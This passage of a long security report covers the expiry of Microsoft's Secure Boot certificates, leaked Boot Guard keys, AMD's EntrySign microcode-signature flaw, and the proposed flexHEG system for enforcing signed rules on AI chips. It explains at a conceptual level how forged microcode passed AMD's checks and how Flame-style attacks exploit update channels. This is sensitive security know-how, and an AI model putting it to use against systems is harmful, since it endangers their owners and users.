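Still, the flaw survived for ten years after Flame in the same part of Windows. A search for certificates with MD5 signatures would have missed it, because the cache did not involve a signature. A search of the source code for MD5 would have found the cache, but probably also many harmless uses. Flame, for example, used MD5 to store a list of website names, and a collision there would have done little damage. Someone has to check, for each use, whether an attacker could supply both inputs and what the program would do if their digests matched. Here, comparing the full certificates before skipping the check would have prevented the attack.

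### Replacing the Secure Boot certificates

Before Windows starts, a PC's firmware can check the signatures on the programs that load it. This check, called Secure Boot, is meant to stop malware that runs before the operating system and can hide from it. Windows Latest describes the keys and lists that it uses:

- The platform key controls the whole configuration. The PC's manufacturer usually installs it.
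- Key exchange keys authorise changes to the two lists below. Microsoft and the manufacturers hold them.
- The allowed list, DB, contains the certificates and hashes of programs that may run.
- The forbidden list, DBX, blocks programs even if the allowed list would accept them.

Most PCs relied on three Microsoft certificates from 2011, which expired between June and October 2026. Microsoft's *Keeping the enterprise secure by default* (2026) lists four replacements.

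| 2011 certificate | 2023 replacement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists |
| Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA 2011 | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 and Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 | Other companies' boot programs, and firmware on add-in cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | Windows UEFI CA 2023 | Windows's own boot programs |

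The second row shows some of the caution that was missing from the licensing service. Separate certificates let a PC accept a graphics card's firmware without also accepting other companies' boot programs.

Microsoft called this the "first global large-scale certificate update to Secure Boot". Some manufacturers started putting the new certificates in PCs in 2024, and Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) says that almost all PCs shipped in 2025 had them. For older PCs, Microsoft included the new certificates in the Windows update of 13 May 2025, but did not apply them automatically at first. Windows has to write them into the firmware's memory, and how the firmware handles this varies by manufacturer. *CVE-2026-21265 Secure Boot Certificate Expiration Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* warns that defects in the firmware can make the change fail or "behave unpredictably".

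The best available figures come from Microsoft's own computers. The company manages about 500,000 Windows devices and began preparing in 2024. It first tried the update on about 35,000 of them, and it succeeded on all but 5%, or roughly 1,750. Microsoft started on the rest in February 2026 and reached 86% of all its devices after 70 days. By August it had reached 97%, with a failure rate below 1%. The remaining 3% would be about 15,000 machines, including meeting-room systems and virtual machines.

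Few other organisations could do as well, because Microsoft's IT staff could ask the people who wrote the update for help and kept loan computers ready in case something went wrong.

### PCs that missed the change

In July 2026, after the first certificates expired, Microsoft paused the update for certain PCs. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reported that incompatible firmware could prevent them from starting, and owners would have to wait for the mainboard manufacturers to fix it. Clubic's *Microsoft reconnaît un problème avec les nouveaux certificats Secure Boot* (2026) also mentioned problems with BitLocker, Windows's disk encryption.

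Manufacturers will never release some of these repairs, because they stop supporting old models. Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, noted that older devices without manufacturer support might be unable to install the new certificates. Later that month, Gizchina's *Microsoft Says It Can't Fully Fix Windows 11 Secure Boot Issues* (2026) reported that Microsoft had confirmed it could not fully fix the problem on older PCs.

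Microsoft also does not send the certificates to PCs that have Secure Boot turned off or run unsupported versions of Windows, which include Windows 10 unless the owner has signed up for extended updates. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) describes the automatic updates as "an assist, not a guarantee" and makes the customer ultimately responsible.

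A successful update can also be lost if someone resets the firmware to its defaults. The firmware has an active copy of the lists, which Windows can change, and a default copy, which only the manufacturer's firmware updates can change. A reset replaces the active copy with the default one, which may lack the new certificates. In that case, the firmware will not run the newer boot program that Windows has installed, and the PC will not start until someone restores the certificate from a USB stick.

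Replacing the mainboard is sometimes the only practical fix. A Windows Latest writer who updated 10 to 15 PCs had two mainboards of the same model. One accepted the update, but the other falsely reported a new processor at every start for about two weeks, until the writer replaced the board.

### Expired but still trusted

*Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported on 24 October that all the 2011 certificates had expired. The last of those that Microsoft lists, Windows Production PCA 2011, expired on 19 October. PCs that never got the 2023 replacements still start, and Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says ordinary Windows updates continue to install. But these PCs can no longer get repairs for the boot program or new entries for the forbidden list. Their owners can still install the 2023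 certificates if the firmware allows it.

The 2011 certificates stay on a PC's allowed list after they expire, and the firmware still accepts old programs signed under them. This keeps PCs working, but it also lets attackers exploit flaws in those programs. Harper (2026), in *Forgotten Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years*, described outdated versions of shim, a small program that Microsoft signs so that Linux can start on PCs with Secure Boot. Attackers could use a genuine old copy to bypass Secure Boot, much as Flame reused genuine Microsoft update files.

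To withdraw trust, someone has to add the old programs or the certificate to each PC's forbidden list. Windows Latest expected Microsoft to start revoking the 2011 Windows certificate in the second half of 2026. Revoking it will also stop some old installation and recovery disks from working, so Microsoft has reason to go slowly. On 2 November, Tittel (2026) described in *Revoking P16 CA-2011 Breaks Secure Boot Stalemate* how he revoked the certificate on one of his own computers. The computer still failed the last test in a volunteer's checking script, and he wrote that it always would.

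Published copies of the forbidden list have also differed. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, compared Microsoft's copy with one published by the UEFI Forum, the industry group responsible for the firmware standard. The Forum's copy lacked some hashes of programs known to defeat Secure Boot. Manufacturers who used it left their customers exposed for more than six months.

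The comparison with 2012 makes firmware look a little slower to update than it is. Microsoft took a few days to release a repair in June 2012, but those few days don't include the time computers took to install it. Microsoft also knew in advance when the Secure Boot certificates would expire, so it could introduce the new ones slowly. In an emergency it could have moved faster, but more PCs might have failed to start. A faulty entry in the Untrusted Store is easier to correct, because Windows usually still runs and can download another update.

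Microsoft will soon have to do this again. Linington reports in *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot* that a version of Secure Boot designed to resist quantum computers will be optional in Windows 11 27H2 and the default in 2028. This version sets new requirements for the firmware, including its memory.

### Keys that nobody can replace

The firmware also needs protection, since anyone who can change it can switch off Secure Boot. On many PCs with Intel processors, a feature called Boot Guard checks the firmware before it runs. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key and records a hash of the matching public key in the hardware by blowing fuses, tiny circuit elements that change permanently. When the PC starts, the hardware hashes the public key that comes with the firmware and compares the result with the recorded hash. If the two match, it uses the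 key to check the firmware's signatures.

This protects the key from malware, which cannot rewrite fuses. But the protection fails if the private key leaks. Matrosov and Pagani, of the firmware security company Binarly, describe three such leaks.

| Year | Source | Boot Guard private keys | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | An online repository of firmware code for Intel's Alder Lake platform | 5 | 47 Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel products, including those affected by another leaked key |
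| 2023 | A ransomware attack on the manufacturer MSI | 4 | 116 MSI devices |
| 2025 | A firmware update package for Clevo computers | 2 | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices |

The MSI attackers released 1.5 terabytes of data, which also included 27 keys for signing firmware updates. In Clevo's case, both private keys were in the package itself, embedded in a program and stored unencrypted in some of the files, so nobody had to break in. The Gigabyte images show that a leak at one company can affect another company's customers.

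When Microsoft distrusted the licensing CAs, it added three entries to a list and signed later updates with other keys. A PC manufacturer cannot do this with a leaked Boot Guard key, because Boot Guard's check runs before any software that could consult an updated list of bad keys. If the manufacturer signs new firmware with a new key, the key's hash will not match the one stored in the PC's fuses, and the PC will reject the firmware. The manufacturer therefore has to keep relying on the leaked key for every later update, while anyone else with a copy can sign malicious firmware that passes the same check. An attacker still needs a way to write that firmware to the PC's memory chip.

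Matrosov and Pagani found that some firmware released in 2025 still relied on keys from the earlier leaks, which they attribute to the fuses. They also describe PKfail, in which manufacturers shipped PCs with test platform keys, some of them labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one of these keys had leaked, and about 10% of the firmware that Binarly examined was affected. Unlike a Boot Guard hash, which is fixed in fuses, a platform key is stored in rewritable memory, so manufacturers could replace it. After Binarly announced the problem in July 2024, the share of affected devices fell sharply, and by May 2025 Binarly had found no affected devices among that year's new models.

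Chip designers can prepare for a leaked key by recording the hashes of several keys at the factory and reserving a fuse to disable each one. The device then has only as many spare keys as the designer planned for, and someone has to keep the spare private keys safe for years. The designer also has to decide who may blow the fuses, because an attacker who disabled every key would leave the device unable to accept new firmware.

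## The AMD processors that accepted forged microcode

Boot Guard failed when manufacturers leaked their private keys. AMD's private key for signing processor updates did not leak, but for years its processors would accept updates that AMD had not signed. Researchers at Google reported the flaw, which they named EntrySign, to AMD on 25 September 2024. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their explanation that the processors hashed each update with a function designed for a different purpose, using an example key from a public standard.

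AMD gave the flaw two CVE numbers. CVE-2024-36347 covers the faulty signature check, and CVE-2024-56161 covers its effect on confidential computing, which is supposed to protect a customer's data from whoever runs the server.

### How a processor accepts new microcode

A processor carries out simple instructions directly in its circuits, but it breaks many complex ones into smaller steps. Built-in code called microcode specifies those steps. The factory microcode is in read-only memory, but the processor also has a small writable memory for patches that override parts of that microcode. Makers can therefore correct some faults in processors they have already sold. Intel, for example, used microcode patches against Spectre, a group of flaws disclosed in 2018 that let programs read data they should not see.

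Patches last only until the computer shuts down, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*, so the firmware or the operating system has to load them again at every start.

Before loading a patch, an AMD processor made two checks:

1. It calculated a digest of the public key that came with the patch and compared this with the digest of AMD's key.
2. It calculated a digest of the microcode and used the public key to check the signature on it.

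The first check works much like Boot Guard's. The processor stores only a digest of AMD's key, so anyone who finds another key with the same digest can pass it off as AMD's.

### A keyed code in place of a hash function

AMD used AES-CMAC to calculate both digests. Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* specifies CMAC as a message authentication code, a short value that two parties calculate from a message and a secret key they share. If two branches of a bank share a key, one can send a payment order with its code, and the other can recalculate the code to check that nobody has changed the order. A thief who alters the amount cannot calculate the new code without the key.

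CMAC only has to resist attackers who do not know the key, while a hash function for signatures, such as SHA-256, has no key and must resist attackers who know everything about how it works. RFC Editor's *The AES-CMAC Algorithm* calls CMAC a "keyed hash function", which makes the two sound more alike than they are.

CMAC fails against someone who knows the key because it is built from AES encryption, which anyone with the key can reverse. An attacker can calculate forwards from the start of a message and backwards from the authentication code they want, then work out what data would connect the two. The Google researchers wrote that an attacker can "correct" the difference between two inputs so that the result stays the same. SHA-256's designers made its steps hard to work back through in this way, even for someone who can see every intermediate value.

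AMD's key was also public. The researchers noticed that the key from an old Zen 1 processor, AMD's first Zen generation, matched one in the US standard for CMAC. NIST's *Updated CMAC Examples* contains twenty worked examples that programmers can use to test their software, with one fixed key for each key size. Perhaps someone at AMD used the example key for testing and nobody replaced it. AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4.

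A secret key would only have delayed the problem. Every Zen processor needed the same key to get the same digests, so extracting it from one would have compromised all the others. The researchers suggested that an attacker could have read it from the chip with an electron microscope or worked it out from the processor's power use. They considered it "a safe assumption that such a key will not remain secret forever".

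### What the researchers demonstrated

The Google team broke both checks. They made new public keys with the same digest as AMD's key. They also made a microcode patch that passed verification with an existing AMD signature.

Their public demonstration changed RDRAND, the instruction that supplies random numbers. According to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*, the altered instruction returned the number 4 every time. Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys that nobody can guess, so a program that relied on RDRAND alone would have made predictable keys.

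When AMD announced the flaw in February 2025, the researchers had confirmed it in Zen 1 to Zen 4. AMD added Zen 5 on 7 April. Nspace and spq (2025) say in *EntrySign* that the method can run arbitrary microcode on all of these generations. AMD's entry in a public database, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-FXG4-QP5Q-79P3* (2025), lists 46 product lines, from laptop chips to servers. One of them is the Instinct MI300A, which combines ordinary processor cores with an AI accelerator.

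Nobody is known to have used EntrySign in an attack. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) repeats AMD's statement that it had received no such reports, and the US cybersecurity agency also recorded no exploitation in July 2025. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary malware, because a malicious patch disappears when the computer shuts down, and whoever loaded it may control the machine's logs.

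### When the attacker runs the machine

An attacker needed administrator rights to load a microcode patch. This limits the danger on an ordinary PC, because an administrator can already install any software and read any file. Malicious microcode would still be harder to detect than ordinary malware, because security software depends on the instructions that the microcode changes.

The flaw mattered more in cloud computing. A cloud company runs many customers' virtual machines on one server, under a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read all of their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP is meant to prevent this. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as an attacker and encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. This should protect the customer from a dishonest employee of the cloud company or an intruder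 who has taken over the server.

Such a person has the access that EntrySign requires. SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections* quotes the researchers as saying that the attacker needs root access (full administrator rights) from outside the virtual machine. A customer therefore could not attack the server from inside a rented virtual machine.

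Encrypting the memory does not protect against malicious microcode, because the processor has to decrypt the data before working on it. The processor's cores also carry out the checks that stop the hypervisor from tampering with a customer's memory. Asad and colleagues list the vendor's microcode among the things SEV-SNP users must trust. AMD acknowledged that an attacker could read and alter a protected virtual machine's data.

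### New firmware for every machine

AMD replaced CMAC in the microcode check with what the researchers call "a custom secure hash function". The old check was in the processor's read-only memory, so AMD could not remove it from chips it had already sold. The firmware apparently has to install the new check each time the computer starts. An update to the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor that starts before the main cores on the same chip, ensures that the new check is in place before those cores can load a patch.

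AMD sent the fix to computer and motherboard manufacturers, who had to build it into firmware for each model. Owners then had to install the firmware and restart their machines. The table gives AMD's dates for its server processors and the minimum version number that a patched machine should show in its attestation report.

| Server processors | Generation | Repair sent to manufacturers | Minimum SNP version in the report |
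|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7001 | Zen 1 | 13 December 2024 | None given |
| EPYC 7002 | Zen 2 | 13 December 2024 | None given |
| EPYC 7003 | Zen 3 | 13 December 2024 | 24 |
| EPYC 9004 | Zen 4 | 16 December 2024 | 23 |
| EPYC 9005 | Zen 5 | Planned for April 2025 | None given |

The first of these repairs came 79 days after Google's report. Google normally publishes flaws sooner, but this time it waited 131 days, until 3 February 2025. It held back the full details and its tools for another month, so that customers could "re-establish trust" in their confidential computing.

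The secret got out early anyway, when Asus mentioned a "microcode signature verification" fix in the January release notes for a test version of its firmware. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, pointed this out on a public mailing list on 21 January and noted that people elsewhere were already discussing how to extract the patch. Asus deleted the line within about a day.

Some owners waited much longer for the repair. The server maker MiTAC published its list of repaired firmware for 12 models on 3 June 2025, more than eight months after Google's report. AMD's target date for repairing one of its embedded processors was May 2025.

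### Machines without the new firmware

An operating system update can make an attack harder but cannot fully repair the flaw. In *x86/microcode/AMD*, Petkov (2025) describes a Linux safeguard that loads an old-style patch only if its SHA-256 digest is on a list in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This protects a machine whose honest administrator has downloaded a bad patch, but a dishonest administrator can turn the safeguard off with a setting Petkov included.

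Machines without the new firmware have also stopped getting new microcode because they cannot verify the new type of signature. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that trying to load a patch with this signature under an older Linux kernel may return the processor to the microcode version in its old firmware. The machine would then lose fixes for other flaws. To prevent this, AMD kept the last compatible patches, from October 2025, available alongside the new ones, and newer kernels load the right one. In April 2026, Ubuntu had this working in its newest release and was still preparing it for earlier ones.

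AMD's bulletin says that some processors can no longer take microcode patches from the operating system once they have the new firmware. These seem to be the older ones, Zen 1 and Zen 2. Any later microcode fix for them would have to come as another firmware update from the manufacturer. A code comment by the Xen Project (2025), which makes a hypervisor, says that Zen 3 to Zen 5 can still take patches from the operating system after the update.

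Even finding out which machines were vulnerable took some work. Xen's developers copied their list of vulnerable microcode versions from Linux because it was the only source they knew of for PC processors. Linux's developers had to correct their own checks several times, partly because they had left out some models.

### How a remote customer can check for the repair

A cloud customer cannot inspect the server's firmware, but SEV-SNP can provide a signed description of the machine, called an attestation report:

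1. The customer sends a random number to their virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine passes it to the AMD Secure Processor and asks for a report.
3. The Secure Processor puts the random number in the report, along with its firmware versions and a digest of the software that the virtual machine started with, and signs it.
4. The customer follows a chain of certificates from the signature to AMD's root key.
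5. The customer checks that the random number is the one they sent, so the report cannot be an old one, and rejects the machine if its SNP version is below AMD's minimum.

An unrepaired server cannot normally sign a report that shows a newer version. The Secure Processor derives the signing key from secrets in the chip's fuses and from the firmware versions. Each version therefore has a different key, and knowing one key does not help anyone calculate another. Malicious microcode on the main cores should not be able to change the report either, because the Secure Processor runs its own firmware.

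A report lists several versions, and customers should check the one used to derive the signing key. After a firmware update, a server may keep signing with the old version's key until AMD's certificate for the new key is available. A customer who insists on the new version would reject some repaired machines during that time.

The attestation report also helps if an administrator reinstalls the old firmware. Demi Marie Obenour raised this possibility on the mailing list in January 2025, and Ormandy did not yet know whether it would work. SEV-SNP lets a server set a minimum firmware version and block anything older. If someone still installed older firmware, the report should show the older version.

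On Zen 3 servers, though, this evidence may be false. Asad and colleagues describe how other researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which the signing keys are derived. With that secret, an attacker could forge a report showing any version, including the repaired one. AMD patched the first step of the attack, but a secret extracted before the patch would presumably remain useful, because it comes from the fuses.

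A newer report format also lists which repairs were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now, so it can reveal a server that has new firmware but has not applied a particular repair. For EntrySign, AMD's bulletin refers customers to the version numbers instead.

### EntrySign and Flame compared

Both attacks got past the hash step without breaking the signature algorithm or recovering the private key. A search for outdated algorithms would have found only the weakness Flame used. AES and CMAC are respected standards, so AMD's design could have passed a review that only compared algorithms with an approved list. To find the flaw, a reviewer would have had to ask what CMAC was being used for, much as someone had to ask what the MD5 cache in CryptoAPI was for.

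EntrySign was also the more powerful attack. Flame's creators needed Microsoft to sign data they had prepared, whereas an attacker with AMD's key could match something AMD had signed years earlier, which is called a second-preimage attack. Because the attacker needed no new signature, neither unpredictable serial numbers nor closer control over what AMD signed would have stopped it.

Both faults lasted for years. AMD started selling Zen processors in 2017, about seven years before Google's report, and Microsoft's licensing service was still using MD5 nearly eight years after the first MD5 collisions. Anyone who requested a licence certificate from Microsoft could see which hash function its signature used. AMD did not publish how its processors checked microcode, so the Google team had to work it out. That secrecy probably deterred some attackers, but it also deterred researchers who might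 have reported the fault sooner.

After AMD released the repair, Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* presented tools for writing and testing custom microcode on unrepaired machines. An owner who wants control over their own processor therefore has a legitimate reason to avoid AMD's update.

The largest difference between EntrySign and Flame is who installs the repair. Flame's victims wanted the repair as soon as Microsoft offered it, but with EntrySign the person responsible for installing new firmware may be the attacker, and AMD cannot make them install it. A cloud customer can only withhold their data until the server produces a report showing the repaired version.

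## How the flexHEG proposal would update rules on AI chips

AMD could not force server owners to install its fix for EntrySign. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security system that could make an AI chip stop working unless its owner kept the chip's rules up to date. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple described it in April 2025 in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

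### A small processor beside the AI chip

The design puts the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a small guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can read the data and instructions that pass through it and block any that break a rule. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can destroy the chip by blowing many tiny fuses. This tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

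The flexHEG proposal is intended mainly for international agreements. A government might limit its AI development if it could be sure its rivals were doing the same, but it would not want foreign inspectors to see its secrets. A guarantee processor could confirm that a developer had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. The whole design would be open source so that rival states could check it for hidden backdoors.

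The flexHEG proposal would make the rules updatable because nobody knows yet which risks from AI will prove serious. States could respond to a new risk by changing a rule instead of negotiating a new treaty. The first firmware would also probably contain bugs that need fixing. The table lists some of the proposed rules.

| Rule | What the guarantee processor would do |
|---|---|
| Training limit | Stop a training run that exceeds a set amount of computation |
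| Required tests | Stop training if the developer skips a scheduled test, or if the model scores above a set limit |
| Controlled deployment | Let a powerful model move only to approved flexHEG chips, with certain safeguards switched on |
| Location | Restrict the chip if it cannot show, from the response time of a trusted server, that it is in a permitted area |

Even the training limit requires careful counting, because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second report, gives an example in which one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept a single running total, the first would count its own 2,000 operations twice and record 5,000 instead of 3,000. Each guarantee processor therefore has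 to keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed and send the whole list along with the data.

The chip cannot enforce rules that depend on things it cannot detect. For example, a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same on the chip whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Three signatures out of five

Most devices accept new firmware if the manufacturer has signed it. Petrie and Aarne replace the manufacturer with a group of n named parties and require signatures from at least k of them. Their pseudocode works as follows:

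1. Calculate the SHA-256 digest of the new firmware.
2. Take the first signature and the name of its supposed signer.
3. Skip it if that name is not on the device's list of authorised signers, or if the device has already counted that signer.
4. Otherwise, check the signature against the digest, using the public key listed for that signer. If it is valid, count the signer.
5. Accept the update as soon as the count reaches k. If not, go on to the next signature, and reject the update if there are none left.

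Suppose that the authorised signers are A, B, C, D and E, and that k is three. An update arrives with six signatures.

| Signature | Result | Signers counted |
|---|---|---|
| A | Valid | 1 |
| A again | Skipped, because A already counts | 1 |
| F | Skipped, because F is not on the list | 1 |
| B, copied from an older update | Invalid, because the digest is different | 1 |
| C | Valid | 2 |
| D | Valid, so the device accepts the update | 3 |

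Without the check for repeated names, A could have approved the update alone by signing it three times. The device already holds every signer's public key, so the pseudocode has no chain of certificates like the one Flame's creators exploited.

A thief would have to steal three private keys to get a false update accepted. Any three of the five parties could also block an update by refusing to sign.

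The number of signatures required can vary with the type of change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a number within a fixed range. With five signers, a new firmware version might need four signatures, and a small adjustment to the training limit only three.

An update can also change the list of signers, the value of k or the approval procedure. The group needs this power to admit a new member or replace a stolen key. But if three signatures were enough for such a change, three members could remove the other two and make all later rules without them. Setting the highest threshold for these updates would be safer.

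### When the signers disagree

The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers what would happen if states were the signers. In its basic version, every member of a small group of major powers must sign each new set of rules. If only k of n votes were needed, the majority could agree on a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. A powerful state would therefore probably demand enough votes to block an update alone. The report puts this at n − k votes, but the correct number is n − k + 1. If three votes out of five are enough, a state with two cannot stop the other three.

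Requiring unanimity would let the state least worried about a risk block a rule against it. Each firmware version would also expire, perhaps after one month at first and after three months later on, and the chips would lock if the states had not unanimously agreed on a successor by then. To avoid this, the report suggests letting a majority extend the current version.

If a single state could grant an extension, it could sign stricter rules along with everyone else, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using them in its own data centres. Those chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but in a group of three, any two members could then refuse an extension and demand concessions from the third.

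One of the report's remedies is to keep each state's signing key inside its own guarantee processor. That processor would number everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting versions. The report leaves the details to further research.

### Licences that expire

An owner who dislikes a new rule can avoid it by not installing the update. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest an operating licence, a signed permission that the chip needs to keep running. Each licence lasts for a limited time and specifies the lowest firmware version it covers. The guarantee processor stops the AI chip if the licence has expired or the firmware is older than that version.

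A command to switch off would be less reliable than a licence the chip needs to keep running, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. Blocking the licence would only make the chip stop. Flame could leave a neighbouring computer vulnerable by keeping Microsoft's repair from it, but a flexHEG chip cut off in the same way would eventually shut down.

Licences and updates can arrive by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection. The operator of an isolated data centre could carry them in on a memory stick or receive them through a data diode, a device that lets data into a network but not out of it.

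It is hard to choose how long a licence should last. With a three-month licence, an owner who had just renewed could ignore a new rule for three months. A one-day licence would cut this to one day, but a failed delivery could halt a whole data centre. Data diodes would make frequent renewal easier because licences could arrive automatically.

The guarantee processor also needs a reliable way to measure time. A secure clock would work, but if the processor instead counted the chip's working cycles, an owner could leave chips idle and save their permitted use for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to discourage this.

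Whoever issues the licences can switch chips off by withholding them. If a licence from any one of several governments were enough, a chip would stop only when all of them refused, but if every government had to sign, any one of them could stop it. The third report considers deliberately giving rival blocs this veto, so that a country falling behind in AI could press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

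### Old versions and permanent rights

Rollback protection stops an owner from going back to old firmware. The device keeps a version number in secure memory and refuses any older firmware. Without this, an owner could install the new rules, prove it to an inspector, and then restore the old ones.

Rollback protection does not make anyone install an update promptly, though. A state could wait until its rivals had updated and meanwhile do what the new rules forbid. An attacker with physical access to the chip might also disturb its voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, which can make a device with no defence against this accept an invalid signature.

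When a licence or a set of rules expires, the chip could fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of stopping completely. This baseline would always allow some uses, such as small clusters of chips or particular programs the authorities had approved as safe. The proposal compares it to a bill of rights, because no later update could take these uses away. The baseline would have to allow enough to protect owners, but not so much that they could manage without a licence.

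Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could patch a security flaw in the baseline without the users' cooperation. The baseline is meant to protect owners' rights, and an authority that could force a repair on owners could also use that power to remove those rights. Boot Guard's permanent key involves a similar trade-off.

Dalrymple's original, more ambitious idea was for the first ruleset to restrict all later ones, for instance by ruling out any update that made chips report to an authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that this is probably not feasible in early versions. Someone would have to define "reporting" precisely enough for a machine to recognise it, and write a layer of firmware that had to be correct from the start, since nobody could change it later. The people in charge might also refuse to limit their own powers.

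Petrie and Aarne also want the signatures to resist quantum computers, which could otherwise work out a signer's private key from the public one. They think AI might bring such computers sooner. They cite zeroRISC's work on quantum-resistant signatures for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, as an example.

### What exists in late 2026

No AI chip on sale seems to accept rules signed by several parties. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in April 2025 measured power use, which can help show what kind of work a chip is doing.

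The flexHEG proposal outlined a research project costing $10 million to $100 million, with the hope that the system would be ready for large-scale use by 2027. It projected deployment within two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing machines. Building the system into new AI chips would take longer, an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work until the new chips had displaced the old ones in advanced AI development. A manufacturer that had started in April 2025 would therefore reach that point in about 2029 at the earliest.

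Some of the necessary parts already exist, such as Secure Boot and rollback protection. Nvidia's AI chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors, including one with access to everything on the chip. Nvidia might be able to turn these into a basic guarantee processor with a firmware update. But under the present system, only Nvidia would need to sign that update, so a foreign government would have to trust an American company.

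Software for checking a chip's location is further along. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It could indicate which country a chip is in, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for compulsory location checks, says working prototypes run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report that Google's parent company uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft. A location check can reveal a smuggled chip, but it does not change what the chip will compute.

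US law may soon require such a check. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). By November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, that the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate's had cleared committee. Negotiators were expected to release the final text in December.

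The Chip Security Act would require much less than flexHEG. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips to detect illegal diversion. Periodic inspections of the buyer's premises would count as such a mechanism, so a chip might need no new technology. Rehman's main complaint is that inspections announced in advance give smugglers time to hide the evidence.

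Reuters reported that Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, planned to have regulators write rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. But the draft described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* prohibits features that could weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process. It doesn't require an off switch, and it leaves stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study.

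### Objections to remote control

Chip makers object even to location checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked. Trade associations also want proof that the technology works at a global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety calls this a catch-22, because nobody can produce that proof without deploying the technology first.

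The risk of remote control is a more serious objection to flexHEG than doubts about its feasibility. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile states could use them too. This objection applies to flexHEG, since the proposal describes a general operating licence as "effectively a remote off-switch". Petrie and Aarne also warn that a state could hide a flaw in the design and use it to shut down a rival's chips or introduce subtle errors, as Stuxnet did in Iran's nuclear equipment.

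Requiring several signatures protects against one government abusing its power, but it worsens the danger that a state will find a way to free its own chips from the rules while its rivals remain bound by them. If that state has a veto, it can refuse to sign any change. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the mere possibility of this might make enforced rules unacceptable to major powers.

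According to that report, an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only verified what their owners had done. A state that caught a rival cheating could then drop its own restrictions immediately, so the rival would gain less of a lead. Chips used this way would not need forced updates or operating licences, because each verification report could include the version of the rules the chip was following.

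## Whether Flame's failures could recur in a chip rule channel

On a flexHEG chip, new rules would follow much the same path as a Windows update. Someone would write them, several parties would approve and sign them, and the chip would check the signatures before installing them. This rule channel might share some of the weaknesses that Flame exploited. Petrie and Aarne do not discuss Flame, and nobody has built their design, so the comparison is inferred from their pseudocode and descriptions.

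| What helped Flame | The flexHEG design |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's licensing service signed with MD5 | Signers use SHA-256 |
| The service signed outsiders' requests automatically | Firmware needs several named signers, but licences might come from an automatic service |
| Licensing certificates could also sign code | The reports leave open whether the same keys may sign rules and licences |
| An attacker could predict what the service would sign | Nothing unpredictable goes into the signed digest |
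| An infected machine could answer update requests | Updates may arrive by any route, so only the signatures protect the chip |
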